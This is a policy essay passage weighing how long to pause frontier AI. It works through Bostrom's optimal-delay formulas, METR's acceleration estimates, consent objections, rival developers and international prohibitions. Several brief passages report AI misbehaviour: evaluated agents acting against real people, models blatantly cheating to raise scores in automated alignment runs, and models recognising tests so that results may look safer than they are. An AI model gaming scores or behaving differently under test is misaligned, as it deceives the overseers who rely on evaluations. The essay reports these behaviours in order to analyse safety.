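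Studying the real system is also dangerous. Bostrom's calculation places the risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch and treats the system as harmless until then. But AISI's agents acted against real people during an evaluation, and AISI notes that this was one of several such incidents in the industry. With an AGI-ready system, the riskiest months might be the same months in which researchers get the windfall of safety progress from studying it.

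A burst of safety progress seems likely for failures that people can measure, but its size for other failures is unknown. It would also require the developer to stop improving the system while researchers study it, because otherwise they would always be studying an outdated version.

### Why a calendar year is a poor unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed its staff. It found that the company's benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the historical pace, in one year. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't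 cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's broader estimate, which allows for more than statistical error, is that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though METR doesn't rule out a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Still, the estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15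 to 1.3 times this year.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). At twice the old pace, a complete six-month halt holds back as much new capability as a year-long halt would have before. Without a halt, safety researchers have half as much time between one level of capability and the next.

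Safety research gets faster too, but perhaps not by as much. Suppose AI speeds up the half of the work that has benchmarks by ten times, and people do the other half at their old speed. Safety research overall then goes only 1.8 times faster, slightly less than METR's figure for capability. If AI speeds up just a quarter of the work, the overall speedup is 1.3 times, and safety falls well behind. Carlsmith says in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that if alignment takes a lot of work that people have to do themselves, developers would have to hold back frontier AI development a great deal.

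The important quantity is how much safety work people and AI finish between one level of capability and the next. A proposal that gives only a number of months leaves this out, because six months could allow a lot of safety work or very little, depending on the year, the share of the work that AI can do, and whether capability research stops in the meantime.

### How much time each camp thinks the work needs

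*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) divides safe development into three factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues that time matters even if AI does most or all of the alignment work, because the AI needs time too.

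The three camps differ on every factor:

| | Safety progress | Risk evaluation | Capability restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Developers, with outside evaluators, can tell when to stop | A slower pace, set by American law |
| **Lifland** | Many years, even with AI helping | Judgments about risk will stay open to dispute for now | A pause now, then a deal that includes China |
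| **Yudkowsky and Soares** | Very long; today's researchers may not be up to it | A launch would almost certainly end in disaster | A global ban with no end date |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how many years a delay should last, but one of their suggestions implies a long wait. Bostrom notes that they propose creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. If that means engineering people before birth, the team couldn't start work for about two decades.

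Lifland wants high confidence before anyone builds dangerous systems. His estimate already allows for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, though he calls those plans nebulous. But Amodei writes that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small." Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were false.

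Part of the disagreement is about how low the risk needs to be. With the illustrative rates above, the risk falls from 20% to under 6% in 15 months, but getting it below 1% takes about another 45 years, nearly all of them in the long tail. Two people could therefore accept the same rates and still ask for delays that differ by decades, if one wants a large reduction in risk and the other wants to be nearly certain of safety. Amodei's phrase "very small" sounds like near certainty, but his figure of a year or two fits a large reduction better.

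The rest of the disagreement depends on how much of the danger comes from failures that a benchmark can catch. If most of it does, the results of Chen and colleagues make an estimate of a year or two believable. If most of it comes from failures that nobody has thought to measure, or that models don't show under test, Lifland's estimate is easier to defend. I think the 2026 evidence on evaluation favors his estimate, because the general weakening of the tools for finding new failures outweighs the success on ten well-known ones, but this evidence can't distinguish five years from many.

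### Signs that a delay is being wasted

Since the benefit depends on what people do with the time, an observer can check for several warning signs while a delay is still running:

- **Nobody has said what the time is for.** AISI named three changes, made them and then resumed testing. Anthropic has promised to extend its six-week pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with safety progress by January, as WPXI reports. Outsiders can hold it to that only if they know what would satisfy it.
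- **The computing power moves to other capability research.** OpenAI's restriction of its Astra models in August mostly shifted computing power to its other models.
- **Test scores improve while the tests get weaker.** A rising pass rate means little if models also recognize more of the tests, or if the hardest test available falls on its first use.
- **Automated research piles up unread.** *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the research group Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy code changes. Researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong impressions. The models sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and the scores often missed the point of the task.
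- **The launch date doesn't respond to the results.** Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on it. If a model fails and the schedule stays the same, the delay has bought information that nobody is using.
- **The weights are no safer and organizations still run the old systems.** In that case the next model will meet the same defenses as it would have met without the delay.

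## Calculating the best length of a delay

Anyone who can estimate what people lose from a year of delay, and how much safer it makes superintelligence, can calculate how long to wait. Bostrom does this for people alive today, scoring each launch date by the number of years they can expect to live. He begins with a simpler choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it.

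### Now or never

On his figures, a successful launch raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and a failed one cuts it to zero. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years when

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence did not slow aging and a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

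### How long to wait

Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's timing formula weighs the two using four numbers:

- *m*₀ = 1/40, the yearly chance of dying before a launch (2.5%)
- *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (0.07%)
- *p*₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
- *g*, the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year

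It is convenient to turn *g* into a continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so that the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). People who launch after *t* years can then expect to live

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total peaks where its slope is zero, which gives the best wait:

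*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The same condition is easier to use as a stopping rule. Wait until the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

and then launch. The starting risk doesn't appear in this rule. A more dangerous start means a longer wait for the same stopping point, and someone who redoes the calculation every year with that year's risk will keep getting the same launch date.

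If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of work would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived through a successful launch, so the loss would also be about 2 points. After that, the loss from each further year of delay is larger than the gain.

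| Risk today | Share of risk removed per year | Stopping point | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 69% | None | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 19% |

Both fast and slow safety progress shorten the wait. Fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove, while slow progress doesn't reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. If progress cut the risk by 1% a year, the first year of waiting would lower a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, while deaths that year would mean a loss of 1.25 points. With no progress, the stopping point would be a risk of 97%, the same as in the now-or-never choice.

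Waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. Bostrom's table has an error in one of these cases. It gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a commenter on the online version found that the formula gives 31.4.

The table gives the best delay to a tenth of a year, but that precision matters little because expected life changes very little near its peak. In the first row, launching at once gives people 700 years on average, and launching after 9.4 years gives them about 910. Launching after either five or fifteen years would give them about 875, which is 4% below the best. Yet the chance of killing everyone would be 30% after five years and 10% after fifteen. Existing people would lose almost no expected life by choosing the later date, so even a modest concern for anything besides their own lifespans would be enough reason to choose it.

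The short waits also depend heavily on the assumed 2.5% death rate, which is about three times the actual rate of 0.77%. With the actual rate, the stopping point in the last row falls from 19% to 6%, and the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. The "launch at once" case also becomes a wait because its stopping point drops to 39%. These corrected figures are still based only on people alive today and on the assumption that success gives them 1,400 years of life.

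### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom adds three refinements to the basic formula, and each one changes how much the far future is worth.

A *discount rate* gives less weight to later years simply because they are later. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, and 40 years count as 18. This makes a successful launch less than twice as good as no launch, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also gives people more reason to wait, because most of the years they would lose by dying before the launch are centuries away and count for little.

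Making life after the launch twice as good has the opposite effect. In some cases it also changes the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait again. Bostrom uses a standard curve from economics, in which the value of a life with *x* good years is proportional to *x*^(1 − γ). He sets γ at 0.26 to fit studies of how people value extra years, so doubling the years makes a life about 1.7 times as good.

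The table shows the best wait in each of the four cases as he adds the refinements one at a time.

| Risk today, share removed per year | Basic formula | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50%, 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
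| 20%, 10% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |

People who expect fast safety progress can agree on a delay without first agreeing about discounting or the quality of future life, because the best delay is between three and four years whatever their views. If they expect slow progress, they have to settle those questions first, because the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years depending on the answers.

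The setting for risk aversion looks low. Bostrom observes that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Someone with γ at 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept the gamble if the chance of dying were just under 40%. Many people would surely turn that down too, so the last column understates the best wait for them.

### Pausing once AGI is ready

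In the formula so far, safety progress is steady and AGI is ready to launch today. Bostrom then drops both assumptions and adds the burst of safety progress he expects once researchers have the real system. In his scenarios, safety work removes 70% of the risk per year for the first 0.3 years after AGI is ready and 25% per year during the following year. For the next five years the rate is 5% or 10%, and after that it is 2%. He keeps the discounting, the better life and the risk aversion.

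The next table gives the best length of pause, counted from the day AGI is ready, in two of his eight scenarios. Both use 5% for the five-year phase. In the second, safety work also removes 5% of the risk in each of the five years before AGI arrives.

| Risk if AGI were launched today | AGI ready now | AGI ready in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months |
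| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

Most of these pauses last a few months or a few years, and considerable risk remains when they end. If AGI were ready now and the starting risk were 20%, the launch would come after 1.3 years, with about a 10% chance of killing everyone.

Three figures recur in the table because they mark the ends of the assumed phases. The burst ends after 3.6 months, the year of fast progress ends at 1.3 years, and the slower phase ends at 6.3 years. Waiting tends to stop being worthwhile when progress slows. If the burst lasted a year instead of 3.6 months, many of the recommended pauses would lengthen to match. The calculation therefore gives much stronger support for pausing until the rapid gains run out than for pausing for any particular number of months.

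Bostrom also considers the case where people can choose how quickly to reach AGI. If it would otherwise take five years and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. At an 80% starting risk, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. He sums up the general pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

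Nobody can skip five years of research, so the first of those plans is useful as a general direction rather than a schedule. It also depends on the burst in safety progress actually happening. If safety progress stayed at 5% a year after AGI arrived, hurrying to AGI would gain no safety and would lose the progress that people could have made on the way.

### Letting test results set the date

In Bostrom's last model, the developers don't know how dangerous the system is, so it doesn't make sense to fix a launch date in advance. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They then revise their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,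 and either launch or keep working.

Leaving aside the safety work between tests, passing the first test lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and passing a second lowers it to 12%. Failing the first test raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

If AGI is ready now and progress is slow after the burst, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. With tests, a system whose true starting risk was 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99% launches after 8.9 years. Tests lengthen the average wait to about five years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario, with faster progress after the burst, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk. Bostrom's overall score still improves because fewer people die waiting for systems that were fairly safe from the start.

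The improvement is small, at most 3.6% across his eight scenarios. He attributes this partly to the tests being crude and infrequent, and better ones would help more. But the developers in his scenarios always get honest results, so anyone who applied his numbers to an AI that can recognize tests might launch it too soon.

A delay designed this way would have no set end date. Its terms would list which results allow a launch and which extend the wait.

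### Weighing humanity's survival

Bostrom cites a simpler model by Binder (2021), which counts the survival of humanity instead of the lifespans of individuals. Its only cost of waiting is the chance that something other than AI wipes humanity out first. Under Binder's rule, people should launch when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success equals that background risk. If the background risk is *h* a year, the stopping point is

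*h*/(*h* + *r*)

Bostrom's stopping point has the same form if we ignore the tiny death rate after a successful launch. The two rules differ only in the danger people face while they wait. An individual's risk of dying is 2.5% a year in Bostrom's figures, whereas Ord's estimates of the risk to humanity as a whole from dangers other than AI average about 0.08% a year.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's rule is after eight months, when the risk is 19%. Under Binder's, it is after about 31 years, when the risk is less than 1%. If the world entered a period in which other technologies posed a 1% risk of extinction every year, Binder's wait would shrink to about eight years. Someone who fears that engineered pandemics will soon be easy to start therefore has a reason to launch sooner, even on the impersonal view.

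The charity evaluator GiveWell made a similar comparison for 2015 to 2100. It used the median estimates from a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford: a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly, come to about 0.16 points a year. Getting safe AI a year sooner would therefore be worth it only if hurrying added less than about 0.16 points to the risk from AI. McAleese's guess is that a year of alignment research removes one point of that risk, about six times as much.

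Few people care only about their own lifespan or only about humanity's survival. A commenter on Bostrom's paper tested a position in between by supposing that existing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the eight-month case, their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch would be delayed until 11 years from now. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Every launch date in the basic table became at least four years later, including those that had been immediate.

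The commenter admits that the method is crude, since it fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of what the sacrifice achieves. An alternative is to put a value on humanity's survival directly. If survival matters as much, in total, as all the long lives that existing people stand to gain, the best wait in the same case is about seven years, with a risk of around 10% at launch. If survival matters ten times as much, the best wait is about 28 years and the risk about 1%. Both calculations ignore other causes of extinction, and including them would shorten the longer wait somewhat.

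### When the benefit is wealth

Bostrom's case for speed rests on longer lives, while *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2024), starts from economic growth. As Bostrom summarizes the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

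A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to yearly growth and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. This ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

The planner's choice depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If it is worth a quarter as much, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

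Wealth alone therefore justifies a large gamble only on the generous assumption that extra money still greatly benefits people who already have plenty. Cures are different because both the risk and the benefit are measured in lives. Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model accepts much more risk when AI can also reduce deaths. The case for speed thus depends more on how far superintelligence would extend lives than on how much economic growth it would bring.

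Later work makes the choice less stark. Houlden (2024), again in Bostrom's summary, adds growth from sources other than AI and lets people become safer by pausing or investing in safety. Both additions give the planner a reason to hold back.

Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that a richer society spends more on protecting itself, so faster growth may raise the chance of long-run survival even if it adds danger in the short run. This argument supports faster growth only if the spending comes before the dangerous technology.

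### Consent

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never asks whether people consent to the risk of launching superintelligence. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. He doesn't insist on unanimous consent, which he concedes would amount to a ban. But he expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept some risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks it would be paternalistic to override them because the calculated benefits of a launch outweigh the risks.

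Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a commenter. A heart patient makes the final decision about surgery, he writes, but can still use an analysis of the odds, and such an analysis is also useful for decisions about AI, no matter who ought to make them. He also expects the actual decision about AI to come from a process that is neither fully legitimate nor morally ideal, which leaves people asking how to nudge that process.

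This answer supports the calculation but doesn't give anyone the right to act on it. A surgeon who has calculated that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent. Long delays would also require consent, since a government that imposed one would be deciding for dying people who might have chosen the risk. A public vote would have to offer both a long delay and the option of going ahead despite the risk.

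### Counting only existing people

Haggstrom's other main objection is to what Bostrom chose to calculate. Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after readers have absorbed it. He thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half might come too late to matter.

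When commenters raised the same point, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to study the parts separately. He also notes that his earlier papers worked out the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments decide.

One critic objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. This objection counts against using the person-affecting view alone, because most people are glad that their ancestors had other priorities.

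Philosophers disagree about the person-affecting view, and *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* sets out the conflicting intuitions. Future lives could contain everything that makes present ones valuable, such as love, joy and knowledge. But if people decline to create someone who would have been happy, nobody is worse off.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a version of the person-affecting view. He argues that a drowning stranger has a complaint if nobody rescues them, but someone who would have been happy has no complaint if nobody creates them. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley replies that cases where one person splits into several bring back problems about as troubling as those the view was meant to avoid. He concludes that impersonal views are better on balance.

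A reader can use the calculation without settling whether future people count. Giving even moderate weight to humanity's survival lengthened the best delay from eight months to at least seven years, so only someone nearly certain that future people don't count should rely on the shortest delays.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He explains that nobody can simply set the launch date and that trying to change it could backfire. The disclaimer is accurate, but his slogan about the harbor is easier to remember. The paper also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that the analogy holds only for existing people. Haggstrom therefore has reason to worry about how policymakers will read the paper.

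### Averages that hide who dies

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his chance of catastrophe can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years would therefore score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. If future generations matter at all, the certain killing, which most people would find monstrous, is less bad because the survivors could rebuild.

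The objection also applies to the more moderate cases. Launching at a 19% risk scores the same as a launch that is certain to kill about 1.5 billion of the people now alive.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. His later models account for some factors that the simplest one omits, such as the declining value of extra years. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery gives some people everything and others nothing.

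These are fair distinctions, but they weaken the case for relying on expected years at all. If it matters morally how people die and how evenly the losses are spread, a launch date chosen by averaging lifespans can be wrong even when every input is right. His risk-averse model doesn't avoid the problem, since in the first worked example it still leads to a launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

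Another commenter on Bostrom's paper points out that death may not be the worst result, since a few powerful people could align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formula counts every failure as zero years of life, so it can't represent outcomes worse than death. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would drop from 97% to just under 49%.

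### Long lives without superintelligence

The now-or-never comparison assumes that people who forgo superintelligence will live about 40 more years. Some of them might live much longer if ordinary medicine, or AI weaker than AGI, could slow aging. If each living person has a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life that way, life expectancy without superintelligence is 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the highest acceptable risk falls to 49%.

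Bostrom does test the effect of such a breakthrough, supposing that death rates drop to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI is ready, before anyone launches it. With a starting risk of 50% and AGI ready now, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. If people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it grows to 14.9 years. Commenters object that he never estimates how likely the breakthrough is. He runs eight scenarios for safety progress but treats longer lives without AGI as a side case, so that possibility doesn't affect his main results.

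In reply, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He is less hopeful about cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks current methods may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He gives no probability for either approach. Longevity research has been slow so far, and he suggests that AI could speed it up before AGI arrives. He counts this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

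The probability of slower aging, which is missing from the calculation, matters most for long delays. Over eight months it would hardly change anyone's prospects, but over 20 years a real chance of slower aging would make waiting much less deadly. A government could raise that chance by paying for the research now, which would save lives whether or not anyone ever built superintelligence.

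## Allowing for rivals, evasion and a pause that never ends

The calculations above assume that someone can choose a launch date and keep to it. In practice, several developers and governments influence the date, and each may be unable to achieve a delay that would be best for the world.

Suppose two developers are equally advanced. Either can launch now with a 20% chance of catastrophe, or wait a year and launch with a 10% chance. If both wait, the world faces a 10% risk. If only one waits, the other launches anyway, so the risk is still 20% and the developer that waited has lost its customers. Both might prefer that everyone wait, but neither can make the world safer by waiting alone.

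Real developers face this pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that described the same pressure on countries as well as companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

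Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause: a leading developer can use up its lead, a government can impose a moratorium, or several governments can agree on a prohibition. How long each pause remains useful depends mostly on the nearest competitor it doesn't cover.

### A leader using up its lead

A developer that is ahead can pause for safety work and still launch first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the case for caution is strong enough to persuade the competitor to pause too.

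The drawback is that leads are short. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead was only a few months. If safety research advances in a burst once AGI is ready, as he assumes, a three-month pause would lower a 20% risk to about 15%, and a six-month pause would lower it to about 13%. The 1.3-year pause that is optimal in his model would lower it to about 10%, so a six-month lead would provide most of the benefit. But if there is no burst and safety work removes only 5% of the risk a year, a six-month pause would lower the risk from 20% to 19.5%.

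A leak or theft can also end a developer's lead early. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that if a developer built very powerful AI and then delayed deployment for safety, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. That is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and pause there. Christiano would instead pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

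OpenAI tried a small version of this kind of pause in response to Astra's hacking ability. It stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, according to 80,000 Hours. The testers then told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Some campaigners want safety-minded companies and countries to stop whether or not anyone else does. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander's argument as being that a joint pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one, stopping alone harms the chances of survival. Mowshowitz replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to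 continue, and that they should ideally tell everyone else to stop as well. In the two-developer example, Alexander is right about the direct effect, because one developer's stop changes nothing by itself and helps only if it persuades the other developer or a government.

### A moratorium in one country

A government can make every developer within its borders stop at once, which removes the competitive pressure between them. A moratorium could legally last as long as the government wanted, but it would make the world safer only until foreign developers caught up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

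That estimate is about a year old, and the gap may have grown since if Alberto is right that two American companies have pulled well ahead. In December 2026, Lifland still thought the gap was far too short for the safety work he wants.

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, a Chinese company moving at the old pace would need about a year to make the progress that Anthropic made in the last six months. It might need less, because copying a method is easier than inventing it and Chinese developers can also use AI in their research. A moratorium could therefore last somewhat longer than the lead suggests, though a full year is not assured.

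Bostrom worries that a moratorium would outlast its usefulness. He thinks this is less likely if officials adopt the moratorium for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. A government could instead allow AGI once developers meet a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but officials would struggle to write criteria precise enough to apply. Governments can also restrain developers without stopping them, through domestic measures such as waiting periods and caps on computing power.

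### A prohibition agreed between countries

An international prohibition could last for years or decades if it covers enough countries. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

A prohibition on AI development could fail whether enforcement is loose or tight. If it is loose, some signatories will cheat, or countries will accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. Tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue, so the prohibition could become permanent.

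Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are evenly matched and about to build dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centers were idle. This would be much easier to verify than a ban on research, because a large data center's electricity use is hard to hide.

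Agreeing to stop may also be easier than agreeing on when to start again. Carlsmith calls these "red-lighting" and "green-lighting". To approve the next step in development, an international body would have to evaluate the systems involved, which he thinks would be difficult unless participating countries shared algorithms and other secrets. Countries could agree to stop first and decide later when to restart, but if some development continued despite the stop, they might have to decide quickly.

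### Work that moves abroad or into the military

A pause can push AI work into worse hands or places. *We're Not Ready* warns that campaigning for a pause too soon could produce a partial one, in which some countries stop and many researchers move to countries that haven't. Bostrom adds that the work could go underground, or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. A national-security exemption would move it into the military, where he expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work.

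The best reply is that large AI projects are hard to move because they need thousands of specialized chips, which come from a handful of factories. Scher and colleagues would use export controls to keep those chips out of countries that refuse to join. This reply is weaker for military projects, because a government is unlikely to enforce a rule against itself. An international agreement that covers all frontier systems and allows foreign inspectors would address this, as Bostrom acknowledges, but it would be harder to negotiate because each military would have to let in its main rival's inspectors.

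One commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that most of the dangers it lists are dangers of failed pauses, and that a failed pause is no argument for going faster. The objection is fair up to a point, but a campaigner who asks for a complete pause may get an incomplete one, so anyone judging the proposal has to consider the version a legislature would probably pass.

### Chips and algorithms that keep improving

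If a pause stops only large training runs, developers can continue to collect chips and improve their methods. The result is an *overhang*, a stock of computing power and techniques that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If the chips available for one training run also doubled every year, a developer could train a model after a three-year pause with the equivalent of 216 times as much computing power as before (27 times from algorithms and 8 times from chips). Safety researchers would have had three more years to work, but without the intermediate models to study.

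The overhang argument is mainly about how to end a pause, though people sometimes take it further and say that faster progress now is safer because it keeps AI's growth smooth. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists that among the common objections to slowing down. When a pause ends, governments could raise the limit in steps, so that developers had to study each new level before going further. They could also restrict chips and research during the pause, which would leave less of an overhang.

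Restrictions on research also matter because a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker every year if algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 100 times the legal limit today would fit under it in a little over four years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave roughly two years' worth of improvement on its own.

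A ban on large training runs would slow some research on better algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But Carlsmith expects algorithms to be much harder to restrain than chips. As algorithms improved, any computing power outside the control of an agreement would become more dangerous, which could limit how long countries that distrust each other would keep to the agreement.

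### Who gains power during a pause

The tools needed to enforce a pause could be abused. A global agreement would involve tracking AI chips, monitoring training runs and watching researchers. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed would raise the risk of permanent tyranny so much that even a successful pause would do more harm than good. A commenter in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, who puts the existential risk from misaligned AI at only about 5%, similarly argues that heavy regulation would not be worth it if it barely reduced that risk and made lasting totalitarianism more likely.

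Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power even more. They expect that if a private company aligned a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Another common reply is that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having become totalitarian.

The comparison with nuclear material holds as long as dangerous AI needs enormous data centers, which few people own. It would fail if algorithms improved so much that ordinary computers were enough, because enforcement would then reach into people's homes. How strong the tyranny objection is therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and how well it slows research.

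Authoritarian states might also gain ground on democracies during a pause. Amodei gives this as a reason to reject one, writing in a passage quoted by Lifland that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A pause in the United States alone would carry this risk.

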